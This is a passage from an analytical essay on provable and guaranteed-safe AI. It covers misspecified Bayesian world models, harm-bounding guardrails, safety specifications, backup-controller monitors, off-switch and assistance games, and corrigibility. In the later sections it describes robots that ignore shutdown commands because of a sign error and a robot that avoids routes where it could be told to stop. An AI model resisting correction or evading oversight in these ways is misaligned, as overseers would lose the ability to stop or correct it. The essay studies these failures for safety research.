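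GS AI also has much of this freedom. Its definition permits probabilistic world models and a small tolerance δ, so a verifier could use the same weather records to certify a crash risk of at most 1 in 10,000 per inspection. The remaining difference is that a GS AI system needs such a certificate before it acts, whereas a well-founded agent only needs to be built so that people can derive its properties. Russell's definition does not specify which properties.

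Some guarantees do not depend on the world model being right. The theorem about suspensions in the login example holds whatever honest strangers actually do. Similarly, an engineer could prove that the drone never flies when it calculates a crash risk above 1 in 10,000. Such proofs are useful, and nobody can prove anything comparable about a large neural network. But a proof that the drone will not hit the wall needs a sound limit on the wind, just as it does in GS AI. If Russell wants guarantees about outcomes, Dickson's objection applies fully to well-founded AI.

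A poor world model does more damage to a well-founded agent than to a GS AI system in one respect. If a GS AI world model is too crude, the gatekeeper will reject many good proposals, but the opaque network can keep making them, and some will pass. A well-founded agent has no second source of proposals, so gaps in scientific knowledge limit both what it can achieve and what anyone can prove about it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that probabilistic programs can include learned components. Designers could use these to fill the gaps, but those parts of the model would be harder to understand.

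How useful a merely probable model is to the agent depends on how much harm a single failure would do. A company that inspects walls with drones can replace a lost one, so it may accept a small, known risk. For DNA synthesis, a well-founded agent could estimate how likely each order is to be dangerous and refer the doubtful ones to human experts, without the complete account of biology that a proof would require. Dickson said of such estimates that knowing a machine will make a dangerous pathogen only 1% of the time is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will.

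## What happens when a reasoning system's own model is wrong

An agent that reasons with a merely probable model can correct its mistakes only if the model can represent the truth. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of the hypotheses it can express is true. Under GS AI, a misspecified world model may let a dangerous proposal past the gatekeeper. In a well-founded agent, the same model also produces the proposal. An agent that searches for the action with the best expected result will tend to find actions that its model overrates, and will then use the same model to estimate their risk. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that sometimes defer to a mentor, describes how an agent in a novel situation may optimise for the wrong world model and so harm itself or act against its designers' values.

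The statistical literature on misspecification is about data analysis and does not discuss well-founded AI. Applying it to Russell's proposal requires an inference, but only a small one, because his login program relies on Bayesian updating, which this literature studies.

### Where Bayesian updating settles

Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a poorly chosen prior (the probabilities an agent starts with) matters less as data accumulate, but that more data generally do not correct a misspecified model.

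With enough data, updating tends to favour the hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *P* is the true distribution of observations and *Q* is a hypothesis, the relative entropy is

D(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations *x*. It is zero if *Q* equals *P*, and it is large if *Q* gives a low probability to things that often happen. Each time the agent observes some *x*, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between hypotheses *Q*<sub>1</sub> and *Q*<sub>2</sub> by *Q*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)/*Q*<sub>2</sub>(*x*). Over *n* independent observations, these factors typically multiply to about

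exp(*n* [D(*P*‖*Q*<sub>2</sub>) − D(*P*‖*Q*<sub>1</sub>)]).

The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of the closer hypothesis, even if both are false.

Suppose strangers on a website recommend each other after 3% of their transactions, but the model allows only two possibilities, 1% and 10%. The relative entropy between the true rate and the model's rate is about 0.013 for 1% and 0.037 for 10%. An agent that starts with even odds and sees 3 recommendations in 100 transactions will favour 1% by about 10 to 1. After 30 recommendations in 1,000 transactions, the odds are about 14 billion to 1, so the agent is practically certain of a figure that is wrong by a factor of three. If it had put the chance that two logins share an owner at 0.1%, one recommendation between them will raise that chance to 9%, when the true rate would raise it to about 3%.

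The general theory is more complicated than this example. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the agent's probabilities concentrate on a set of one or more hypotheses. He also gave an example in which they never settle within that set. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, showed that the probabilities concentrate around the closest hypothesis when the prior gives enough weight to its neighbourhood and the model is not too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that the usual condition on the prior is not enough by itself.

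Misspecification is not always harmful. Kleijn and van der Vaart considered an analyst who fits a curve to data and wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Under their conditions, the analyst still finds the right curve, since the false assumption is about the errors rather than the curve.

In another case of curve fitting, a false assumption about noise made Bayesian updating fail. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated each data point by tossing a coin. On heads, they drew a random *x* between −1 and 1 and set *y* to random noise around zero. On tails, they set both to exactly zero. The best curve is a flat line at zero. Their model included this line and gave it substantial prior weight, but it wrongly assumed that the noise was equally strong everywhere. As data accumulated, Bayesian updating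 shifted towards ever more complicated curves, which predicted badly. The points at exactly zero caused this failure, even though they all lay on the correct line. Without them, Bayesian updating worked very well.

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair weakens the influence of the data by raising the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power η before applying Bayes' rule. Ordinary updating has η = 1, and at η = 0 the agent ignores the data. Their method, SafeBayes, uses the data to set η. With 100 points, it set η to about 0.4 and predicted well. They caution that further study is needed to determine whether such failures occur with real-world data.

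SafeBayes chooses a small η only if the agent's probabilities remain spread over several hypotheses. In the website example they concentrate quickly on 1%, so the method would probably not correct the error. Even a smaller η could only make the agent less sure of 1%, without adding the missing 3% to its hypotheses.

### The careful fraudster

Russell's login program assumes that two logins with the same dishonest owner recommend each other after a transaction with probability 0.99. Suppose that one fraudster knows this and never lets his accounts recommend each other. Two of them have a transaction, and no recommendation follows. With the same assumed figures as before (a starting probability of 0.001, and a 1% chance that strangers recommend each other), Bayes' rule gives

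P(same owner | no recommendation) = (0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.00001.

Under the program's assumptions, 100 of every 100,000 such pairs should have a shared owner, and only one of those 100 should produce no recommendation. Of the pairs with different owners, 98,901 should produce none. The pair in question does have a shared owner, so the agent began with too low a probability of shared ownership. It then made that probability about a hundred times lower, even though every line of the program is understandable and the arithmetic is right.

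The agent also has evidence from transactions, because a dishonest person's logins trade with one another more often than strangers' logins do. Russell doesn't say how much more often. If it is 20 times as often, each pair that trades without a recommendation multiplies the odds of a shared owner by 20/99, or about one fifth. So the more of the fraudster's logins the agent examines, the more certain it becomes that they belong to different people. The transactions outweigh the missing recommendations only if the fraudster's logins trade more than 99 times as often as strangers' logins.

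Collecting data on known fraudsters may not reveal the mistake. If investigators examine only the accounts the program flags, they will mostly catch people whose accounts recommend each other. Their records will then seem to confirm the 0.99.

A programmer can fix this particular error by adding a second type of dishonest owner to the model, which is a small change, but someone has to think of it. If half of all dishonest owners never let their accounts recommend each other, the lack of a recommendation lowers the probability only from 0.001 to about 0.0005.

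### Models with unknown objects

An obvious reply is that a good model should allow for things its author does not know about. Russell has worked on this for many years. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi, Russell and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language for open-universe models, which describe worlds where nobody knows in advance how many objects exist or which observations come from the same object.

In *BLOG*, a class presentation about that paper, Ferris gives the example of an urn with an unknown number of balls, each equally likely to be blue or green. Someone draws a ball, records its colour with a 20% chance of error, and puts it back. The questions are how many balls there are and whether the same ball was drawn twice. Suppose the first two recorded colours are blue and green. If the same ball was drawn twice, the observer must have made exactly one mistake, which has a probability of 2 ×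 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two different balls produce different recorded colours with probability 0.5. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds that it was the same ball by 0.64, without ruling it out. A model with a fixed list of labelled balls could not represent the question of whether the same ball was drawn twice.

This flexibility requires more computation. *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2012), which Russell co-authored, reported that general inference methods for these models were far less efficient than methods for more restricted models, and offered a faster method.

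Open-universe models do not solve the problem of the careful fraudster. The login program is already an open-universe model, since it leaves open how many people exist, how many logins each owns and which logins belong together. The agent can conclude that there are more fraudsters than anyone suspected, but it will assume that they all recommend their own accounts. The language allows any number of objects, but only of the kinds and with the behaviours that the programmer described.

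### Checking the model against the data

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another. If every hypothesis makes the data extremely improbable, the agent's probabilities still add up to one, and it may be very confident in one of the hypotheses. A statistician can look for such cases by checking whether the model as a whole could plausibly have produced the data.

The login program suits this kind of check because anyone can run it to generate imaginary websites. Suppose the fraudster's accounts trade heavily among themselves but never recommend each other. That would be strange whether the accounts belonged to strangers, who seldom trade so much, or to one person, whose accounts nearly always recommend each other. An engineer could generate a million imaginary websites and count how many contain such a cluster. If almost none do, the program is probably missing something, and the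 agent could refer the case to a person before acting.

The check works only if the engineer thinks to count such clusters. A few fraudulent accounts among millions will hardly change the website's overall averages, and a fraudster who knows about the check can trade less. The engineer also can't tell from a failed check what is missing from the model.

Statisticians also use sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption to see whether the conclusion changes. According to Jewson, many analysts just try whichever alternatives come to mind. Formal versions examine a whole class of models around the original one, but they are rare, partly because the parameters of different models are often not directly comparable.

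### Using a set of distributions

An agent can build this caution into its reasoning by using several distributions at once, much as a GS AI world model may allow a range of wind speeds. Suppose that instead of using 0.99, the programmer assumes only that accounts with a shared owner recommend each other with a probability between 0 and 0.99. The agent then calculates the lowest and highest probability of shared ownership for each observation.

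| Observation after the transaction | Original program | Program with a range |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 9% | 0% to 9% |
| No recommendation | 0.001% | 0.001% to 0.1% |

If the agent uses the top of the range when deciding whether to trust a pair of accounts, the fraudster gains nothing by avoiding recommendations, because the top stays at about the original 0.1%. This corrects the error but prevents the agent from learning much of what it otherwise could, so the range is the probabilistic counterpart of a vacuous guarantee. For example, a website that suspends accounts only when the bottom of the range is high could never suspend any because of recommendations, since the bottom is zero however many it observes.

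The range may also exclude the true distribution. It covers every rate of recommendation up to 0.99, but it assumes that the rate is the same for all dishonest owners and that each honest person owns one login. No distribution in the range accounts for a fraudster who pays honest people to lend him their logins.

### A bound on harm from a Bayesian oracle

In the login example, the programmer chose the range by hand. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using data to choose which theories to take seriously. Its guardrail would estimate the probability of harm from each action an AI proposes and block those above a threshold. The true probability is unknown because nobody knows which theory of the world is true, so the paper derives an upper limit on that probability.

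The guardrail ranks theories from most to least probable given the data. For some small number α, it keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let *p* be the prior probability of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of failure that the designers will accept. If α is less than δ*p*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every proposed action,

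P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any theory kept.

The proof relies on the true theory having generated the data. Misleading data can lower the theory's probability for a while, but the chance that this probability ever falls below δ*p* is at most δ. Unless that happens, the probability always exceeds α, so the guardrail keeps the true theory, and the highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the true one. The observations do not have to be independent.

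Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict a 0.1%, 0.2% and 30% chance of harm from an action. The probability-weighted average is about 0.4%, so a guardrail that used the average with a threshold of 1% would allow the action. If *p* is 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005. With that α, a guardrail that used the highest prediction would keep all three theories and block the action, because 30% is above the threshold.

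Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with random rewards, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. This imitates a conflict between safety and what a user wants, such as profit. The average rewards depended on a hidden ten-digit string of zeros and ones, and the agent initially treated all 1,024 possible strings as equally likely. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to 0 prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. With α between these extremes, it performed much like a guardrail that used the simple average.

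The theorem would guarantee a failure rate of at most 5% in this game only if α were below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the overcautious end. The experiment also did not test misspecification, because the true string was always among the 1,024 that the agent considered.

The bound depends on the true theory having some prior probability. Otherwise, *p* is zero and no α is small enough. Bengio and colleagues note that if observations are independent, the agent's probabilities will still converge on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. This does not restore the bound, because the closest theory may predict everyday observations well and still be wrong about harm. They list as an open problem whether bounds based on partial theories could remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything.

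The cautious approach does help when the true theory is in the set but the data cannot single it out. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that correctly predicts harm with one that predicts only what the system will record as harm. Both theories make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the records, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail is very likely to keep both theories, and it can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering counts as harm under the correct theory.

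### Priors broad enough to include the truth

If the guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list, designers can try to list every theory. The best-known attempt is AIXI, an idealised agent described by Marcus Hutter, whose prior covers roughly every environment that a computer program could generate. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* uses this idea, and its guarantee of good performance depends on the prior weight of the true environment. Its agent can hand control to a mentor. The expected number of exploratory handovers in the first *T* steps grows no faster than *T*<sup>2/3</sup> log *T*, so they take up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

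Bengio's later work on "Scientist AI", a proposed system that makes predictions without goals of its own, also starts from a very broad prior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such a system should consider several competing explanations to avoid overconfidence, and should prefer shorter theories among those that fit the data. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explicitly require that at least one causal model in the class be correct. They defend this by noting that their models may use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which can express every known scientific model.

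This reply largely succeeds against strict misspecification, if some program can describe the world. But a prior that favours short theories may give the true one very little weight. Suppose each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior probability, and the true theory is 100 bits longer than a rival that predicts recommendations 1% of the time when the real rate is 3%. The odds against the true theory start at about 10<sup>30</sup> to 1. Each transaction adds an average of 0.019 bits of evidence for the true theory, so the agent needs about 5,300 transactions to reach even odds. A website can collect that many in a day, but for a kind of disaster that has never happened, there may be no evidence at all, and the agent will continue to favour the shorter theory. The oracle bound would still hold, but only with an α so small that the guardrail would take almost any alarming theory into account.

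In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove a safety theorem in which the dangers are those that an ideal reasoner would foresee from the prior and the data. They acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether such a reasoner would recognise the real hazards.

Using a prior over all programs also means losing some of what Russell wants from well-founded AI, because a program selected from all possible programs may predict well but be as hard to understand as a neural network. Computing with such a prior is difficult too.

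### Whether explicit meaning makes errors easier to find

Russell argues in his slides that black-box AI is unlikely to provide the assurance, transparency and explainability that people need. His examples of failures in current systems include altered road signs that image classifiers misread, and a game of Go that a program rated about 5,200 lost to a human rated about 2,300, despite a nine-stone head start. These examples show that neural networks can have serious flaws that don't appear in their ordinary performance, but not that people would find similar flaws sooner in a probabilistic program. Russell reports no experiment that compares the two.

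The login example gives some support to his view. An analyst who changes 0.99 to 0 and runs the program again will see the probability of shared ownership rise about a hundredfold, from 0.00001 to 0.001. The analyst then knows that the conclusion depends on this assumption, and can ask a fraud investigator whether it is true. Explicit meaning therefore helps people trace and correct an error they already suspect.

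Explicit parameters are less help in noticing that a model is wrong. Statisticians' models have had them for generations, yet Jewson finds that formal sensitivity analysis is still rare. He also warns that even some very complex models can be misspecified, and that a model should not lose its interpretability to gain flexibility.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues proposed combining a neural network with explicit meaning. The network estimates probabilities for statements in ordinary language, and the system can return the statements it relied on as an explanation. Training penalises explanations whose stated probabilities are inconsistent with each other. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could still hold beliefs it cannot express in such statements.

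In the careful fraudster's case, such an explanation might be that the two accounts did not recommend each other, and that accounts with a single dishonest owner nearly always do. An investigator who has met such a fraudster would reject the second claim at once, but one who has seen only the cases the program flagged would probably accept it.

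## Whether safety can be written down as a specification

In GS AI, the safety specification has to determine which outcomes are acceptable, because even a completely accurate world model does not. Critics doubt that anyone can write such a specification for the harms that matter most.

Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels: properties, which are the things that should always or never be true; a specification, which describes what the system does; an implementation, which does it; and reality, which is what people ultimately care about. He considers each gap between neighbouring levels a substantial difficulty for every kind of formal method.

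On the website from the login example, the property might be that honest customers keep their accounts. The specification forbids any suspension unless the probability of shared ownership exceeds 50%, and the implementation is the code. A proof can show that the code meets the specification, but not that the specification guarantees the property. Here it doesn't, because it allows the website to suspend an honest woman who keeps one account for herself and another for her shop. Hatfield-Dodds's own tool, Hypothesis, skips the specification and checks properties directly against the running program, mainly by trying random inputs. This avoids the gap between specification and property, but it doesn't prove that the property always holds.

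### Harms that nobody can list

The database-server example from the discussion of Dickson's essay illustrates the gap between property and specification. It is easy to specify that a program never affects anything outside itself, but such a program would be useless. A program that may query other people's servers can trigger an undiscovered flaw through a sequence of innocent queries, and nobody can name that flaw in a specification in advance. The participant who raised the example called it an easier case than the human body, because engineers can copy and simulate software exactly but cannot do the same with a body.

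One answer is to have the server's owner prove that it withstands any sequence of queries, so that the program's author would have nothing to prove about it. Omohundro's replies in that discussion suggest this approach, since he described his aim as making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. The approach replaces a requirement that nobody can state with many that people can, but it works only for things that people can redesign.

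Nobody can redesign the human mind to withstand manipulation. Ammann describes GS AI as meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter asked her how to specify that an AI will not do this. A teacher, a salesman and a swindler may all use the same sentence, so forbidding certain words would not be enough. The specification would have to describe effects on the listener and define which are illegitimate.

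Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar case, a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The developers could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs, which is difficult with a black box. Or they could use a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the number of users who complain. Complaints may track harm well in ordinary use, but an AI that searches hard for advice that draws no complaints may find advice that harms people without their noticing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

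Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7 (a complete account of everything people might want in every context). Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties are at level 3. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but some of its terms are neural networks that have learned concepts such as harm from examples. A proof at this level shows that the AI will not do what the network classifies as harm, so its value depends on how accurate those classifications are.

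### What the narrower specifications give up

Ammann replies that GS AI does not have to formalise human values. One specification can define the states that the system must not enter, and another can describe the task. For an electricity grid, the forbidden states might include any in which the frequency is outside certain limits. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can define how much distance a car must keep from other objects, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

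The drawback is that the forbidden region can be defined only in terms of quantities in the model. If the grid's model contains frequencies and loads but no hospitals, a controller may keep the frequency within its limits by cutting power to a hospital, and the proof will still be valid.

Her second reply is that the verifier can sometimes check something easier than safety, namely whether a trusted backup could still rescue the system. She cites the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller that nobody has verified runs the system and a simple, conservative controller stands by. Suppose a drone is 10 metres from a wall in still air and approaching it at 8 metres per second. It can accelerate or brake at 4 metres per second squared, and it makes a decision every tenth of a second. The backup does nothing but brake. From speed *v* it needs

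*v*² / (2 × 4) metres

to stop, which is 8 metres at present. If the advanced controller accelerates towards the wall for one step, the drone will be 9.18 metres away and need 8.82 metres to stop. After a second such step it would be 8.32 metres away and need 9.68. A monitor that looks two steps ahead therefore permits the first step and hands control to the backup before the second, and the drone stops 36 centimetres from the wall. Nobody had to understand the advanced controller or verify a whole flight.

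This saves considerable work, but it depends on having a backup that works from every state in the permitted region. A drone can brake, but no controller can recall a virus after its release or a message after someone has read it, so the method does not cover the threats that Dickson and the commenters raised. Someone also has to specify what the backup must achieve, which for the drone is simply to avoid the wall.

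Ammann's remaining reply is to exclude some domains, including chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety in it. The commenter who asked about psychology had already expected the proposal to mean either not building such AIs or using them only for tasks with verifiable solutions, and he asked how much valuable work that would leave. Ammann's plan is close to the second option, since people would receive verified solutions from the AI but not converse with it. This answers the question about manipulation by removing the opportunity for it, but it also rules out the most familiar use of AI.

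### Russell's red lines

Neither Hatfield-Dodds nor the commenters aimed the objection at well-founded AI, but Russell concedes much of it. In his 2024 talk, he said that "safe" is too general a property to define, because it depends on context and culture. He would have regulators name a few obviously unsafe behaviours and require developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross these red lines, rather than prove that the systems are safe. His examples are AI systems that copy themselves without permission, break into other computers, or advise terrorists on biological weapons. He wants the lines to be clear enough for software to detect a violation, and he wants a detector that nobody can remove, with an off switch as a backup.

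Some of these examples are easier to specify than others. Copying is an operation on files, so a rule against it resembles the approved list for DNA synthesis. Breaking into a computer is harder to specify, because a sequence of queries that looks harmless may exploit an unknown flaw. Advice to terrorists raises the chatbot problem again on a smaller scale, since the same answer about growing bacteria can help a student or a terrorist. An AI could also do a great deal of harm without crossing any of the lines.

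A well-founded agent would have one advantage here, though Russell does not claim it. Its beliefs are explicit probabilities, so an engineer could prove that it never does what it believes to be harmful. For example, the proof could show that the agent never sends a query when it calculates more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining unauthorised access. This rule covers security flaws that the engineer never thought of, as long as the agent's model gives them enough weight. It does not cover flaws that the agent's model also omits, and the engineer must still define "unauthorised".

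### Assistance games and the off switch

Russell's more ambitious answer is to have the machine pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, rather than give it a written objective. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues for this on the grounds that people will almost never manage to state their objectives completely and correctly. An assistance game formalizes the idea. A human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The machine starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it based on what the human does, including choices, commands and inaction.

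The obvious way to combine assistance games with well-founded AI is to write the distribution over preferences and the model of human behaviour as explicit parts of the agent's probabilistic program. Russell does not set out this approach in detail.

The best-known result about these games concerns whether a machine will let people turn it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) analyses a robot with three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the human, and switching off is worth 0.

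Suppose a robot tidying a flat finds a box of old letters. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the owner would be glad of the space, in which case throwing the box away is worth 10, and a 20% chance that the letters matter to her, in which case throwing it away loses 30. Throwing the box away immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the robot asks first and the owner always answers correctly, it gains 10 in the first case and loses nothing in the second, so asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot asks because it would learn from a refusal that throwing the box away was bad.

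Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the human decides rationally, waiting is better than the next best option by

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] P(*U* < 0) }.

In the example, Δ is 6, the smaller of 8 and 6, and this is the difference between asking and acting. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The designers do not need a rule about letters, or even about off switches.

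But people make mistakes. The table compares the robot above with one that is 99% sure the owner wants the space. It also includes an owner who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Ask an owner who never errs | Ask an owner who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The first robot would still ask if the owner erred 40% of the time, while the second stops asking once her error rate passes about 3%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with no uncertainty will defer only to a perfectly rational human. Not deferring can be the right behaviour. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. They need to give it the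 right amount of uncertainty, and that is itself a claim about human preferences that may be false.

### How deference fails

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when the programmers make a mistake. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In his example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, the programmers have written a plus sign instead of a minus sign. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever θ is. The human's orders can inform it only about θ, so they make no difference. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. These cases lower the human's average payoff by 2.5, which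 is more than all the other cases can add.

Adding a shutdown command does not help, because shutting down would be wrong under every value of θ that the faulty robot considers possible. The off-switch theorem does not apply, since it assumes that the robot has not ruled out the truth. As with the careful fraudster, the error is outside what the agent can learn. An off switch is meant to work when other precautions have failed, which is when Carey's robot ignores it.

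A less obvious mistake is to misread how people act on their preferences. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants the first shape, which requires the next block to go at the side. The second shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that people pick their moves as if they were working alone, choosing at random among the equally good ones. When it sees a block go to the side, its probability for the first shape rises from *b* to at most

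2*b* / (1 + *b*).

If *b* starts at 0.3, it rises only to 0.46, so the robot still favours the second shape and puts the last block on top. If the person instead starts by placing a block on top, the robot adds one at the side. Either way, it completes the wrong shape. Whenever the robot initially gives the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, it will complete that shape whatever the person does.

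They fix this by giving the robot a better model of human behaviour, in which people choose moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape could have signalled this by placing a block on top, so the robot can now infer from a block at the side that the person wants the first shape. This works in one step for a class of games in which each goal has a move that can single it out. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the worry that such a robot may be more sensitive to whether people behave as it assumes, but argue that it at least responds more readily to what people do.

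Deference can fail even without a mistake, if the human and the machine know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), another paper co-authored by Russell, describes an assistant that has obtained code to delete some files. The user's operating system is equally likely to be old or new, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to suit the old system or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Suitable code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new. New code crashes the old system, which is worth −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, which is worth −1. Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user's best response is to agree only when she has the new system, for an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75.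 The best policy for both of them therefore includes running some code without asking her. If the assistant could tell her everything it had seen, it could leave the decision to her, but Garber and colleagues show that limited communication sometimes makes it defer less.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning, and that even one that does might not learn people's actual preferences.

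### Preferences that do not fit the game

All these examples assume that the human has a reward function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the function the machine is trying to learn does not exist.

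Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a machine can become less deferential if it assumes people can always rank their options. Developers often train language models on data from people who must pick the better of two answers. Someone who cannot compare the two may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that assumes people can always rank the answers will treat the reversal as a mistake, and it has less reason to ask people if it thinks they often make mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the machine's model include options that a person cannot rank.

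Preferences also change, and Russell warns in his 2022 essay that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to differ from one round to the next, but requires the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins. This assumption excludes machines that influence what people want. Assistance games therefore still face the question that the commenter put to Ammann about specifying that an AI will not exploit human psychology. Designers would have to say which influences on a person's preferences are legitimate.

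### Learning the specification

Several of the proposed repairs reintroduce a written rule. Carey wants a small shutdown module with code that engineers can verify, and it must work even if the rest of the system contains large errors. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of environments, no single reward function can make an agent meet a standard set of conditions for accepting correction and shutdown. It proposes separate rewards in a strict order, so that no gain on the task can outweigh the higher-ranked safety rewards. Benavoli and colleagues likewise give shutdown instructions absolute priority over the task.

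Stopping on command is much easier to specify than safety, but a rule that only requires obedience lets the robot avoid receiving the command. In one of Carey's games, the robot always obeys the command when it receives it, so it takes a route on which nobody can give it. The rule must therefore also forbid evasion, which can take forms that its author did not foresee. Requiring obedience without exception also means that the robot must stop when a toddler tells it to.

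Learning people's preferences removes part of the original objection. Nobody has to list every possible harm in advance, because the owner can object to losing her letters even if no designer thought of letters. But the designers now have to specify how her behaviour reveals what she wants. Dalrymple and colleagues, who consider assistance games a possible source of specifications for GS AI, point out that these games require assumptions about how human behaviour relates to preferences. They add that most kinds of data cannot identify a single reward function, even in unlimited quantity. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumes perfect rationality will conclude that the player wanted to lose. To conclude otherwise, it needs a model of how people make mistakes, and it cannot determine from the moves alone which model is right.

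So the objection now applies to the model of human behaviour, where it is in one way harder to answer than the objection about the physical world. An engineer who doubts the drone's wind limit can measure the wind, but preferences can be inferred only from what people say and do, and the meaning of that evidence is in doubt.

Well-founded AI would at least let people read this model. An inspector could find Carey's plus sign by checking the program's expected payoff when θ is 1 and seeing 54 instead of a large loss. But a misjudged probability looks the same as a correct one. If the robot in the flat is 99% sure when the evidence justifies only 80%, and the owner errs 10% of the time, it will throw the letters away without asking. It calculates an expected gain of 9.6 each time but gains only 2 on average, whereas asking would gain an average of 6.6.

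## The computational cost of proof and of probabilistic inference

Even with an accurate world model and a good specification, a verifier still has to show that the AI meets the specification, and a well-founded agent has to compute what its model implies before it acts. Critics of provable safety tend to conflate three arguments that verification must fail: neural networks have too many weights, the world has too many states, and no computer can answer some of the questions. These arguments rest on different mathematical results, which rule out different things.

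### Verifying neural networks

A theoretical result supports Hatfield-Dodds's objection that even small AI models, with a few billion parameters, are too large to verify. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type, is NP-complete. No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0, so each one is either active or inactive. Once the active ReLUs are identified, the rest is simple linear arithmetic.

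A network with one input *x* and two ReLUs can compute max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*). A verifier can prove that the output always equals the input by checking four cases, one for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. If only the first ReLU is active, the output is *x*. If only the second is active, the output is −(−*x*), which is also *x*. They are never both active, and they are both inactive only when *x* is 0, which makes the output 0. A network with *n* ReLUs can produce 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, which is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 ReLUs.

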